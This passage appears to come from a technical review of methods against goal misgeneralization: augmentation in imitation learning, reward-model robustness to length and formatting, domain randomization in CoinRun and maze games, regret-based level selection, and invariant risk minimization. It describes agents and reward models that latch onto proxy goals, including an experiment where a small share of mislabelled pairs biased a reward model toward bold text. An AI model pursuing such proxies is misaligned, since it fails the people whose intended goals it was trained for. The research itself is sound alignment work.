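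Invariance can even hide a missed goal. New shapes hardly affected GAIL in MatchRegions and FixColour, where shape is irrelevant. In ClusterShape, where shape decides which blocks belong together, the score fell from 0.44 to 0.01. An agent that simply ignored shape would produce both results, and only the ClusterShape result would reveal the problem. (It can't be the whole story, because new colours also ruined ClusterShape.)

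Colour changes added little. In behavioural cloning, noise and colour changes without shifts and rotations left the score on new colours at 0.33, the same as with no augmentation. But this is weak evidence against recolouring, because the augmentation changed hues by at most about 9 degrees, far too little to turn a red block green. A much larger hue change would probably have left the correct behaviour the same in all eight tasks, since none depends on a particular colour and the program changed every pixel's hue by the same amount, so blocks that matched would still have matched.

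MAGICAL is also limited as evidence about goal inference because its trained policies were tested in new settings without further training. A low score could mean that the discriminator had learned the wrong goal or that the policy had never learned the necessary movements. Training a new policy on the discriminator's reward in a new layout would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiments did not include this. Apprenticeship learning, the only baseline that fits an explicit reward, scored 0.51 on MoveToRegion in the demonstrated setting and close to zero on the other tasks. Toyer and colleagues suspect that its image features were inadequate.

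### Augmentation against learned representations

*An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer et al., 2022), by some of the same researchers, then compared augmentation with five methods that learn a representation of the images. It used ten tasks, including three from MAGICAL. Some of the methods reconstruct the current or next image, one infers the action between two frames, and others learn to recognize altered copies of an image or frames that follow one another.

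None of the five representation methods consistently beat behavioural cloning with well-tuned augmentation. Adding or removing augmentation usually made a bigger difference than adding a representation method. This agrees with earlier results from reinforcement learning with a known reward, where RAD and DrQ showed that augmentation alone could produce large gains.

| Task | Cloning without augmentation | Cloning with | GAIL without | GAIL with |
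|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 452 | 874 | 89 | 221 |
| Finger-spin | 940 | 730 | 0 | 868 |
| Fruitbot, new levels | 2.2 | 13.7 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| MatchRegions | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| MoveToRegion | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

(The scales differ between the benchmarks, and higher is better in each.)

Augmentation can hurt imitation learning when it changes an image in a way that also changes the correct action. In the finger-spin task, the right action depends on the angle of a simulated finger, so rotating the image but keeping the original action produces a wrong training example. Chen and colleagues think this is why augmentation lowered the behavioral cloning score from 940 to 730.

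In the same task, augmenting the discriminator's images raised GAIL's score from 0 to 868. The claim is no truer there, since the discriminator also receives the action. But image-based discriminators need strong regularization, and the random alterations provide it. Augmentation can therefore improve a score by making training work at all, without giving the learner any information about the goal.

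Learning a representation from augmented copies of images does not ensure that it focuses on the goal. Chen and colleagues found that in CoinRun, one such method, SimCLR, attended mainly to the background. The background's outline changes quickly as the player moves, which helps to tell frames apart.

They also noticed that another learned representation grouped CoinRun frames more clearly by the expert's expected return than by the expert's action. This suggested to them that representation learning might help more with inferring rewards than with copying actions. Pretraining GAIL's discriminator this way brought little benefit, but they regard the question as open because a GAIL discriminator doesn't generally end up as a valid reward function.

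### Newer tests on physical robots

Benchmark designers have been slow to follow MAGICAL's example. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) found that many imitation benchmarks still had too little variation between training and evaluation, and introduced a maze benchmark that controls the layout, start and goal separately. Recent work on augmentation has mostly moved to real robots and generated scenery.

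In *Augmentron*, Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) replaced half of 1,793 real demonstrations with copies that had new surroundings or a new table surface, keeping the amount of data and the number of training steps the same. Across three tasks, such as placing a cup on a saucer, success rose from 66.7% to 76.7% in the original setting, from 18.0% to 45.3% with unfamiliar objects on the table, and from 50.7% to 67.3% on a reflective steel surface. Each figure covers 150 attempts, but they trained only one policy per task and training set, so some of the difference may come from chance in training.

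Crude alterations also worked fairly well. In a separate comparison, covering the background with noise and similar distortions gave 52.0% success with unfamiliar objects, against 66.0% for a version of Augmentron trained on more data. Simple variation may account for much of the benefit, although crude alterations gave only 6% success at putting a flower in a vase, compared with 44% for Augmentron.

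The pipeline leaves the robot and the objects mentioned in the task annotations unchanged, and it may repaint the rest. It therefore works like a mask and has the same weakness. If the demonstrator steered around a laptop that the annotations leave out, the pipeline could paint over the laptop but keep the detour. *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (2026) also alters the regions that matter to the task, which requires more knowledge of which variations are harmless.

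Data augmentation can improve results on a robustness test for reasons other than the one its designer proposed. In simulation, ReShoot's largest improvement was 22.5 percentage points on changed camera viewpoints, which its alterations never targeted. It showed no improvement under changed lighting, even though many of its edits mentioned lighting. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to the generator redrawing the whole scene each time, so that the policy trained on the same movement under many appearances.

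Both robot studies train policies to copy actions. For tests of augmentation on a learned reward, the best evidence comes from language models.

### Length and style in language-model reward models

A reward model for a language model scores responses to prompts. Length and style can mislead it because people often prefer responses that are longer or neatly formatted. Text is easy to augment because a program can make new comparisons by recombining or rewriting responses.

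*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary training can't always determine whether a feature such as length influences the preference. Its proof uses a case in which quality and the feature are perfectly correlated, the same problem as with the cup and the screen. When the correlation is weaker, a reward model can still do well by counting words. If the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, picking the longer one is right 80% of the time.

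Their remedy borrows responses from other prompts and labels the new pairs by rule.

- A response written for the prompt beats a borrowed one, even if people had rejected it in the original comparison.
- Two borrowed responses tie.

A borrowed response can be long or short regardless of the prompt, so length no longer correlates with being preferred. Adding these pairs deals with length roughly as repainting dealt with the screen. Liu and colleagues made 14 new pairs per original, took a random half, and kept the pairs in that half for which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set grew from 700,000 to 2.4 million pairs.

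On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code are less affected by such features in the first place.

They also used the learned reward to pick the best of 64 responses that a language model wrote to each prompt. This is a harder test because selection can favor responses that the reward model overrates. On AlpacaEval 2, where an automated judge compares the chosen responses with GPT-4's, the win rate after correcting for length was 40.5% with the ordinary reward model and 62.8% with RRM. The average chosen response was 2,992 characters long with the ordinary model and 1,770 with RRM. Choosing from 64 responses instead of 8 added 15 points with RRM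 and fewer than 4 with the ordinary model, so RRM's reward was more reliable under stricter selection.

The ties contributed little to this. In a related test, a language model trained on the reward model's choices had a corrected win rate of 52.5% with ties and 51.7% without, compared with 33.5% when trained on the ordinary reward model's choices. Most of the benefit seems to come from pairs in which a relevant response beats an irrelevant one.

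Such pairs differ in topic as well as length. In none of them is a short correct answer preferred to a long wrong answer to the same question, so a flexible network could learn to ignore length when the answers differ in topic and still favour the longer answer when both are relevant. The shorter responses suggest that this mostly didn't happen, but the way the pairs are constructed doesn't rule it out.

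### Pairs that differ only in style, or only in substance

Comparing a response with a restyled copy of itself isolates the distractor better. In *SteerRM* (2026), a language model wrote responses with Markdown formatting and then removed only the formatting marks. A program checked that no marks remained, and people inspected 50 pairs for changes in content. If a reward model scores the two versions differently, the formatting caused the difference.

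Such pairs can strongly affect training, even when their labels are wrong. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) started from 71,600 ordinary preferences and added deliberately mislabelled pairs, in which a bold or list-formatted response was marked as better than its plain counterpart. These pairs made up only about 2% of the training data, yet the resulting reward model favoured bold text in 89.0% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%. When two responses have the same content, only formatting can explain the label. Correctly labelled pairs of this kind should influence the model about as efficiently as mislabelled ones.

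Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present Crome, which also teaches the reward model what should matter.

1. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer to the question good, such as accuracy.
2. It rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of these qualities, and the better version gets the preference.
3. The program attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
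4. It keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

For a tie with reward gap Δ, the loss is

L_tie = −½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

The loss is smallest at Δ = 0, where it equals 0.693, and rises to 1.127 when the gap is 2 in either direction. The method doesn't require a list of distractors. If a clearer answer is also longer, training on the pair from step 2 rewards both clarity and length, while training on the same pair under an unrelated question discourages a preference for length by itself.

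| Reward model (Gemma-2-9B, comparing pairs) | RewardBench average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

With Bradley–Terry reward models built on the same language model, Crome averaged 85.5% and RRM 83.5%, but Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat (65.8% against 69.2%).

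Srivastava and colleagues tried other sources of ties. Every version with ties was more accurate than one with only the pairs from step 2. Ties from unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reworded prompts and responses, the best version used ties made by rewriting the losing answer to give it the winner's content while keeping its own style. Paraphrasing is the simplest option, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which makes the tie label false.

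Some of Crome's advantage probably comes from the rewriting model's judgment of what makes an answer good. When the open model Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter, the average was 85.2%, still above RRM's 82.5% but by a smaller margin. If the rewriter gets a goal wrong, the same procedure would train that error into the reward model.

RRM and Crome both focus on pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) generates new training examples from failures that it detects automatically.

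### When length is part of the goal

Treating length or style as a distractor can repeat the colour-sorting error, because these features sometimes matter. Someone who asks for a detailed explanation, for example, may prefer the longer answer because it contains more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Bu and colleagues that weakened the link between reward and length, either by balancing length in the data or by splitting the reward into separate length and quality parts. Both remedies lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people wanted the longer response.

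Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, make a more cautious use of restyled responses. (They are a different group from the one behind RRM.) They don't add the restyled responses to the training data. A program removes surface features from the preferred response and measures how much the reward gap changes, with an extra penalty if the preference flips. With s for the resulting sensitivity, the original comparison gets the weight

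w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If the gap falls from 2.0 to 1.6 without a flip, the comparison gets 0.6 of its normal weight. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences between responses, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. The program has to keep updating the weights during training, because weights computed beforehand lowered the smaller model's overall score from 69.0% to 66.4%. This is probably because a model that hasn't yet learned a shortcut can't be used to identify the comparisons that encourage it.

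Reweighting helps only if some comparisons already contradict the shortcut. The lab's recordings of the cup contain none, but repainted copies would add some.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender mentioned, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. For example, a person's sex may matter to a medical question but not to a request for spreadsheet help. Training encourages answers of equal quality only for the pairs where the difference is irrelevant.

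This method trains the language model and leaves the reward model unchanged, so it has to work around the reward model's bias. Demir and colleagues found that the reward model they used gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. One version of the method therefore swaps the demographic words in one prompt's responses and scores them alongside the other prompt's responses under a single prompt, so any shift the prompt causes affects both sets equally. They report smaller differences between groups with no loss of overall quality, and the models still adapted their answers where the demographic information was relevant.

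## Domain randomization

Domain randomization trains a system across many versions of an environment, which a program draws at random from a fixed distribution. The scene changes before anyone acts in it, so a new scene can require a different action. Data augmentation can't provide that different action because it alters recordings of past behaviour. Whether domain randomization protects against learning the wrong goal depends on which parts of the scene vary.

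### Randomizing appearance

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, wanted a network trained only on crude simulated images to locate an object on a table for a real robot. For every training image, the simulator drew new textures, lights, object positions and a slightly different camera position, and added up to ten distractor objects. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checks, with no attempt at realism. They hoped that, with enough variation, the real world would look to the network like another version of the simulation.

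The detectors worked well on real photographs, with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of them picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts. The protection was fairly specific to what had varied in training. Removing distractor objects from training raised the error on real scenes with distractors from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm, but raised it only from 1.3 cm to 1.5 cm when the target was alone on the table.

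The goal was never in doubt in this experiment, because every image came with the target's exact position from the simulator. The random textures also built in the assumption that colour is irrelevant, since the detector had to recognize its target by shape and size.

Randomizing appearance separates the goal from a proxy only if the proxy is a visual feature. In the lab with the cup and the screen, randomizing the screen's colour independently of where the cup ends up would produce scenes in which the goal and the proxy differ. Randomizing the table texture and lighting would not, even over a hundred thousand scenes, if the screen was still blue for every success and grey for every failure.

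### Moving the coin

An agent can train in varied environments without learning the right goal, as happened in CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run past the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on levels with different obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. That variety made the agent good at getting through levels but did not teach it to prefer the coin to the end of the level.

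They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Randomizing just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and randomizing more helped further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of positions. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. The training positions were spaced 10% apart, so the coin was short of the end in roughly two-thirds of the training levels, but by no more than 20% of the level's length.

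The two groups disagree slightly about the original agent. Shah and colleagues found that it scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it seems to have collected coins only by running into them. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than it would have if it couldn't see the coin. The groups used different training algorithms, which may explain the difference.

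Moving the goal slightly isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze and then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

It can also be hard to tell which factor to randomize. In CoinRun, a wall marks the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so the policy had apparently learned to move right rather than to run to the wall. But the critic, the part of the training algorithm that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. A designer who guessed that the agent was running to the wall, and varied only the wall's appearance, would have left the policy's actual proxy in place.

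In another of their mazes, the target was a yellow diagonal line at a random position. The random placement prevented the agent from using position as a proxy for the goal, but the target's colour and shape always occurred together. When the agent later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

Sometimes the factor that needs to vary is one that few people would consider part of the scene, such as episode length. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could also collect shields for protection. In the 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In longer episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. Shah and colleagues regard anticipating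 all the relevant kinds of diversity as a core difficulty of the approach, and it is hard to see how a designer could list every feature that happens to stay constant during training.

### How rare is too rare

If designers can't list the relevant factors, they can randomize widely and hope that some of the resulting situations distinguish the proxy from the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how many such situations are needed when the reward is known. They call each version of an environment a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a true return more than C below the best possible.

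Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share in deployment, and suppose that all other levels are non-distinguishing. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the very best policy, so let ε be how far below the best average return it may stop. Their Theorem 1 says that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies

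V(π; training) ≥ V*(training) − ε  and  V(π; deployment) < V*(deployment) − βC

Here V is the average true return over a mix of levels, and V* is the highest average any policy could get. The policy is good enough to pass training but can do very badly afterwards. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in a distinguishing one, so its average loss in training is at most α.

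Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 0.01 of the best return. Suppose also that the right behaviour earns 1 in every level, while pursuing the proxy earns 1 in ordinary levels and 0 in distinguishing ones. The proxy policy then averages 0.99 in training, just close enough to the best return for training to stop. If 95% of deployment levels are distinguishing, its average falls to 0.05.

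Raising α slightly above ε doesn't make training safe. With 2% distinguishing levels and the same tolerance, training would reject a policy that always pursues the proxy, but it would accept one that does so in half of the distinguishing levels. That policy would average 0.525 in deployment. The theorem shows only that training would accept such policies. Whether training finds one depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran experiments.

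The experiments used three maze games in which a mouse sees the whole maze as a grid of ones and zeros. The share of distinguishing levels in training varied from 0.001% to 10%, and the trained policies were tested only on distinguishing levels.

| Game | True goal | Proxy | Share at which domain randomization worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | about 10% |
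| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | reach the coin | move right | 2% |

Below these shares, the policies still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in levels that distinguished it from the goal, so they had learned to play the game but with the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues tried no share between zero and 2% in CoinRun, so the threshold there could be lower. But 2% would not have been enough in two of the three mazes, so it is a poor rule of thumb.

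The differences may partly reflect how prominent the proxy is in the learner's input. In Cheese on a Dish, six layers of the grid showed the dish's position and only one showed the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues removed the five extra layers, domain randomization was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. With more dish layers, it was much more likely to fail. The number of rare situations a learner needs therefore depends on its representation, and a mask or object-based input that makes the proxy less prominent could reduce that number.

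Training for longer also gives the policy more experience of rare levels and, in terms of Theorem 1, should reduce ε. It helped somewhat in Cheese on a Dish. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the policy gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. When the share was smaller, domain randomization still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the methods described next did after 200 million.

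### Selecting levels by regret

A fixed distribution gives a rare level little weight however badly the policy does in it. The alternative is to look for levels in which the policy falls short and train on those more often. The shortfall is the policy's regret, the best possible return in a level minus the return the policy gets there:

G(π; level) = V*(level) − V(π; level)

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing expected regret under the worst possible mix of levels, an objective called minimax expected regret. In the example with 1% distinguishing levels, the proxy policy's average regret over the training levels is 0.01. If a program instead chose the levels with the greatest regret, the policy would train only on distinguishing levels, where its regret is 1, and its good performance on the other 99% would no longer lower the average.

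Their Theorem 2 turns this into a guarantee. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also gets within ε of the best return in deployment:

V(π; deployment) ≥ V*(deployment) − ε

The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could be optimal in all of them. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in any mix of levels. This bound holds no matter how rare distinguishing levels are in the original distribution, but only for levels that the program can select.

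Searching every level is impractical, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations. Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a store of 4,096 levels, adds newly drawn ones if their estimated regret is high, and trains only on stored levels. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could create more distinguishing levels from existing ones but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

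Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return. The practical version uses the highest return achieved so far on the level. For comparison, the researchers also used an exact solution from a graph algorithm, which would not be available in most real tasks.

In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing, while every regret-based method worked with 1%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels, it succeeded only if its edits could create them. Each run took about twice as long as one with domain randomization.

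In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret did worse than plain domain randomization. The distinguishing levels have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance. Suppose the best possible score in such a level is three chests, but no attempt has opened more than one. The estimate then treats one chest as the best possible score, so a policy that opens one chest seems to have no regret even though it misses two. As a result, the program stops selecting such levels. ACCEL's edits seem to have made this worse by giving it more freedom to choose levels based on the wrong estimates.

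Selecting levels with a low return requires no estimate of the best possible return, but when Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it, the program mostly selected mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable for most training mixes, compared with 18% of ordinary levels. The policies learned almost nothing, even about ordinary levels. Selecting by regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in an unsolvable level is zero, so a policy can't fall short of it.

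### When the reward is unknown

These methods need a correct reward in the rare levels, which a learner doing goal inference doesn't have. If the reward is misidentified, selecting levels by regret can do harm. Suppose the learner has inferred that the goal is to reach the corner. A mouse that instead goes to cheese elsewhere in the maze then has a regret of 1, so the program would pick the mazes that distinguish the two goals and use them to train the mouse to stop looking for cheese.

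In goal inference, a person has to supply the right answer in those situations. A simulator can give out rewards for 200 million steps, but a person may provide only a few dozen demonstrations. If 1% of randomly drawn scenes distinguish the intended goal from the alternative, 50 demonstrations have only a 39% chance of including even one such scene. A designer who knows that the screen's colour is the problem can instead choose the colour by coin flip, which breaks the link between cup and screen in about half the scenes.

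Recent work on collecting robot demonstrations mostly relies on that kind of knowledge. *D²-VLA* (2026) has 50 demonstrations for each of ten tasks in which a robot must remember something it saw earlier. The designers varied factors such as the colour of a cue, the identity of an object and the side on which it appears. For several tasks they followed a balanced schedule of combinations instead of choosing them at random, which is sensible with so few demonstrations. They caution that this weakens particular correlations but does not rule out every other cue, since camera positions and the layout of destinations could stay fixed.

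The timing of randomization also matters. In *Learning to Stack* (2026), people demonstrated a cube-stacking task in virtual reality. The program moved the cubes before each demonstration, so the person had to respond to the new positions, which produced new evidence about their goal. It varied textures and brightness only later, when it replayed the recorded movements to make training images. This was ordinary augmentation and added no evidence about the goal.

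A program can also generate the response to a new position, but this requires a stronger assumption. *PGDG* (2026) starts from a single demonstration and moves the object. It keeps the robot hand's path the same relative to the object, so if a cup moves 10 cm to the left, the whole path does too, apart from a short connecting movement at the start. This gives many demonstrations in new places, but someone has to specify which object the path should follow. If they chose the wrong one, every generated demonstration would repeat the mistake.

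When the demonstrations already exist, rebalancing them can have a similar effect to randomization. *CUPID* (2025) describes a robot that takes a book from a shelf either by pulling it out horizontally or by another method that works when a second book lies on top. The two strategies were equally common in the demonstrations, but horizontal pulling usually occurred with a white background. In tests with a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, which made that book fall. It succeeded 44% of the time, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which covers the same experiment. CUPID estimates which demonstrations contribute to failures. After it removed half of them, success rose to 84%.

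The correlation in that data was imperfect, so the data included exceptions to keep. Even so, the cause was not straightforward to find. Another method, which learned to tell failed attempts from successful ones, seems to have identified the stacked book as the cause rather than the background.

Domain randomization can require a lot of data even for imitation learning. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), success on a transfer task fell from 89% to 23% when the test scenes differed from the training scenes. Domain randomization helped, but it needed extensive sampling, and the training scenes had to be relevant to the test. A policy that learned which parts of the input to ignore needed much less data to do about as well as the best policies trained with randomization.

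### Choosing the scene in which to ask

If human input is expensive, it makes sense to choose scenes rather than draw them at random. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt regret to a learner that doesn't know the reward. The learner keeps a belief P over possible rewards and selects the environment T that solves

max over T of [ min over π of E_{R∼P}( V*_R(T) − V_R(π; T) ) ]

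Here V_R(π; T) is the return of policy π in environment T if R is the true reward, and V*_R(T) is the best possible return under R. For each environment, the learner finds the policy with the smallest average gap between these two returns across the possible rewards. It then selects the environment where that smallest average gap is largest for the demonstration.

The example of the cup and the screen shows why this works without a known reward. Suppose the learner considers the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) equally likely. In the original lab, putting the cup on the tray in front of blue is best under both, so the expected regret is 0 and another demonstration there wouldn't help. In a room where the robot can either put the cup on the tray in front of grey or leave it off the tray in front of blue, each choice loses 2 under one of the rewards and nothing under the other, so the expected regret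 is 1. The learner therefore asks for a demonstration in this room, and the person's choice helps show which weights are correct.

Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested the method on a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava. The learner could add or move obstacles, and saw two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and the lava strips. In a single fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the others. Random mazes also failed to reveal all the goals, and some were impossible to solve, which wasted the expert's time.

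In a larger test, the researchers compared chosen and random environments using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL designed to learn a reusable reward. Each learner received 50 demonstrations in total. They then trained a new policy on each learned reward in environments where the task had not been demonstrated.

| Task | One environment | Random environments | Chosen environments |
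|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with added walls | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

(A score of 100 matches the expert and 0 matches a random policy.)

This is some of the most direct evidence that randomizing environments can improve an inferred reward, because each reward was used to train a new policy, which was then scored with the true reward. Random environments clearly beat a single one in Hopper and HalfCheetah. Choosing the environments deliberately helped further in the maze and Swimmer, but in Hopper and HalfCheetah the differences were within the noise. In Swimmer, however, policies that copied the expert did better than policies trained on any of the learned rewards. The environments differed in their walls, gravity or the simulated body, and none included a distractor that could be mistaken for the goal. The experiment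 therefore tests whether a reward still works when the physics change, which is related to goal misidentification but not the same.

Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, apply a similar idea to preferences. If the only grassy route is also the shortest, for instance, a person's choice of that route doesn't reveal whether they like grass or short routes. A delivery robot can instead imagine the same map with different terrain and ask about that. CRED does this in four steps:

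1. It samples several different sets of reward weights from its current belief.
2. In a candidate environment, it finds the best trajectory for each set of weights.
3. It picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty about the weights the most.
4. It searches for the environment in which this reduction is greatest, and asks the person about the pair found there.

The expected reduction in uncertainty is H(w) − E[H(w | answer)], where H is the entropy of the belief about the weights w. If the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally likely, the entropy is one bit. Comparing a success in front of blue with a failure in front of grey is not expected to reduce it. Comparing a success in front of grey with a failure in front of blue should reduce it by 0.47 bits.

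Tung and colleagues tested CRED on a lunar lander, a robot arm at a table and a delivery robot. They report that it learned more accurate rewards than earlier methods while asking fewer questions, and participants in a user study rated it more highly. An earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), also found that the learned rewards transferred better to new environments, but notes that training a policy for every sampled reward can take a long time.

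CRED's reward is a weighted sum of features that a designer has listed in advance, such as path length and terrain type, so the method can look for a scene that separates grass from distance. A reward model that learns its own features from camera images has no such list. If all its candidate rewards depend on the screen, they won't differ on the scene that would reveal the mistake.

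## Invariant risk minimization and the conditions it needs

Domain randomization needs a person or simulator to supply the right answer in new scenes. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can use existing recordings if the link between distractor and goal varies between their sources. IRM treats each source as a training environment, so each recording must be labeled with its source.

Suppose two labs have recorded a robot trying to put a cup on a tray. In each lab, a person has labelled half the attempts as successes (y = 1) and half as failures (y = −1). The learner sees two inputs, x and z, each also either 1 or −1. The input x comes from a cup detector and agrees with the label 75% of the time in both labs. The input z is the colour of the screen, 1 for blue and −1 for grey, and it agrees with the label 90% of the time in lab A and 80% in lab B. The errors in the two inputs are independent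 given the label.

In both labs, the screen predicts the label better than the detector does. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, minimizes the average loss over all the recordings, so the predictor it produces relies mainly on the screen. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses the same percentages. If the screen's agreement with the label later falls to 10%, the ordinary predictor is wrong 90% of the time.

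### Invariant causal prediction

IRM grew out of a statistical method for finding causes, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. They assume that a target Y depends on some set S* of the input variables in the same way in every environment:

Y = μ + X·γ + ε

The weights γ are nonzero only for variables in S*. The noise ε has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the variables in S*. Anything else about the inputs may change between environments. In a linear causal model without hidden common causes, the direct causes of Y meet this assumption as long as no environment interferes with Y itself. The method has three steps:

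1. For every subset of the variables, it tests whether a single regression fits all the environments, with the same coefficients and the same spread of errors.
2. It keeps the subsets that pass.
3. It reports only the variables that all of these subsets contain.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every reported variable belongs to S*. This is because S* passes its test with at least that probability, and when it passes, every variable common to all passing subsets is in S*.

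The method achieves this by being very conservative: it reports only variables that appear in every subset that passes. With only one environment, the empty subset passes, so the method reports nothing. A version for yes-or-no labels would also report nothing in the two labs. The subset {x} passes and both subsets containing z fail, but the empty subset also passes because half the attempts succeed in each lab, and it shares no variable with {x}.

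There are 2^p subsets of p variables, or about 4.2 million for the 22 features of the taxi model. The variables also have to be meaningful. In a camera image they would be pixels, and no set of pixels is a plausible cause of the judgment that the cup is on the tray.

### The two-level objective and its practical version

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, replaced the search over subsets with a learned representation Φ, which can be a neural network. A predictor w takes the output of Φ and predicts the label. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is:

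minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: in every environment e, no other predictor on top of Φ has a lower R_e than w.

For the usual losses, the constraint requires the average label at each value of Φ to be the same in every environment. In the example, Φ = x satisfies it, because 75% of attempts with x = 1 succeed in both labs. Φ = z doesn't, because 90% of attempts in front of blue succeed in lab A and 80% in lab B. A representation that discards everything also satisfies the constraint, but its loss is higher, so IRM selects x, whereas invariant causal prediction reported nothing.

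The result is the same in log-odds, which correspond to the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. The best log-odds weight for x is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both labs. The best weight for z is ln 9 = 2.20 in lab A and ln 4 = 1.39 in lab B, so no predictor that uses z alone can be optimal in both.

The objective is very hard to optimize because each constraint is itself an optimization problem. A program would have to find the best predictor in every environment to check a single Φ, and every training step changes Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues simplified it in three steps to get the practical version, IRMv1:

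1. They turned the constraint into a penalty on how far w is from optimal in each environment.
2. They measured this with the slope of the loss. The distance between w and the environment's best predictor seems more natural, but it misbehaves. If Φ shrinks z by a small factor c, the best predictor makes up for it with a weight proportional to 1/c. The distance therefore grows without limit as c approaches 0, even though c = 0 is the solution.
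3. They fixed w at the number 1. Any rescaling of w can move into Φ, and leaving both free would let the learner reduce the penalty by making Φ tiny and w huge.

The result is:

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ( d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1 )² ]

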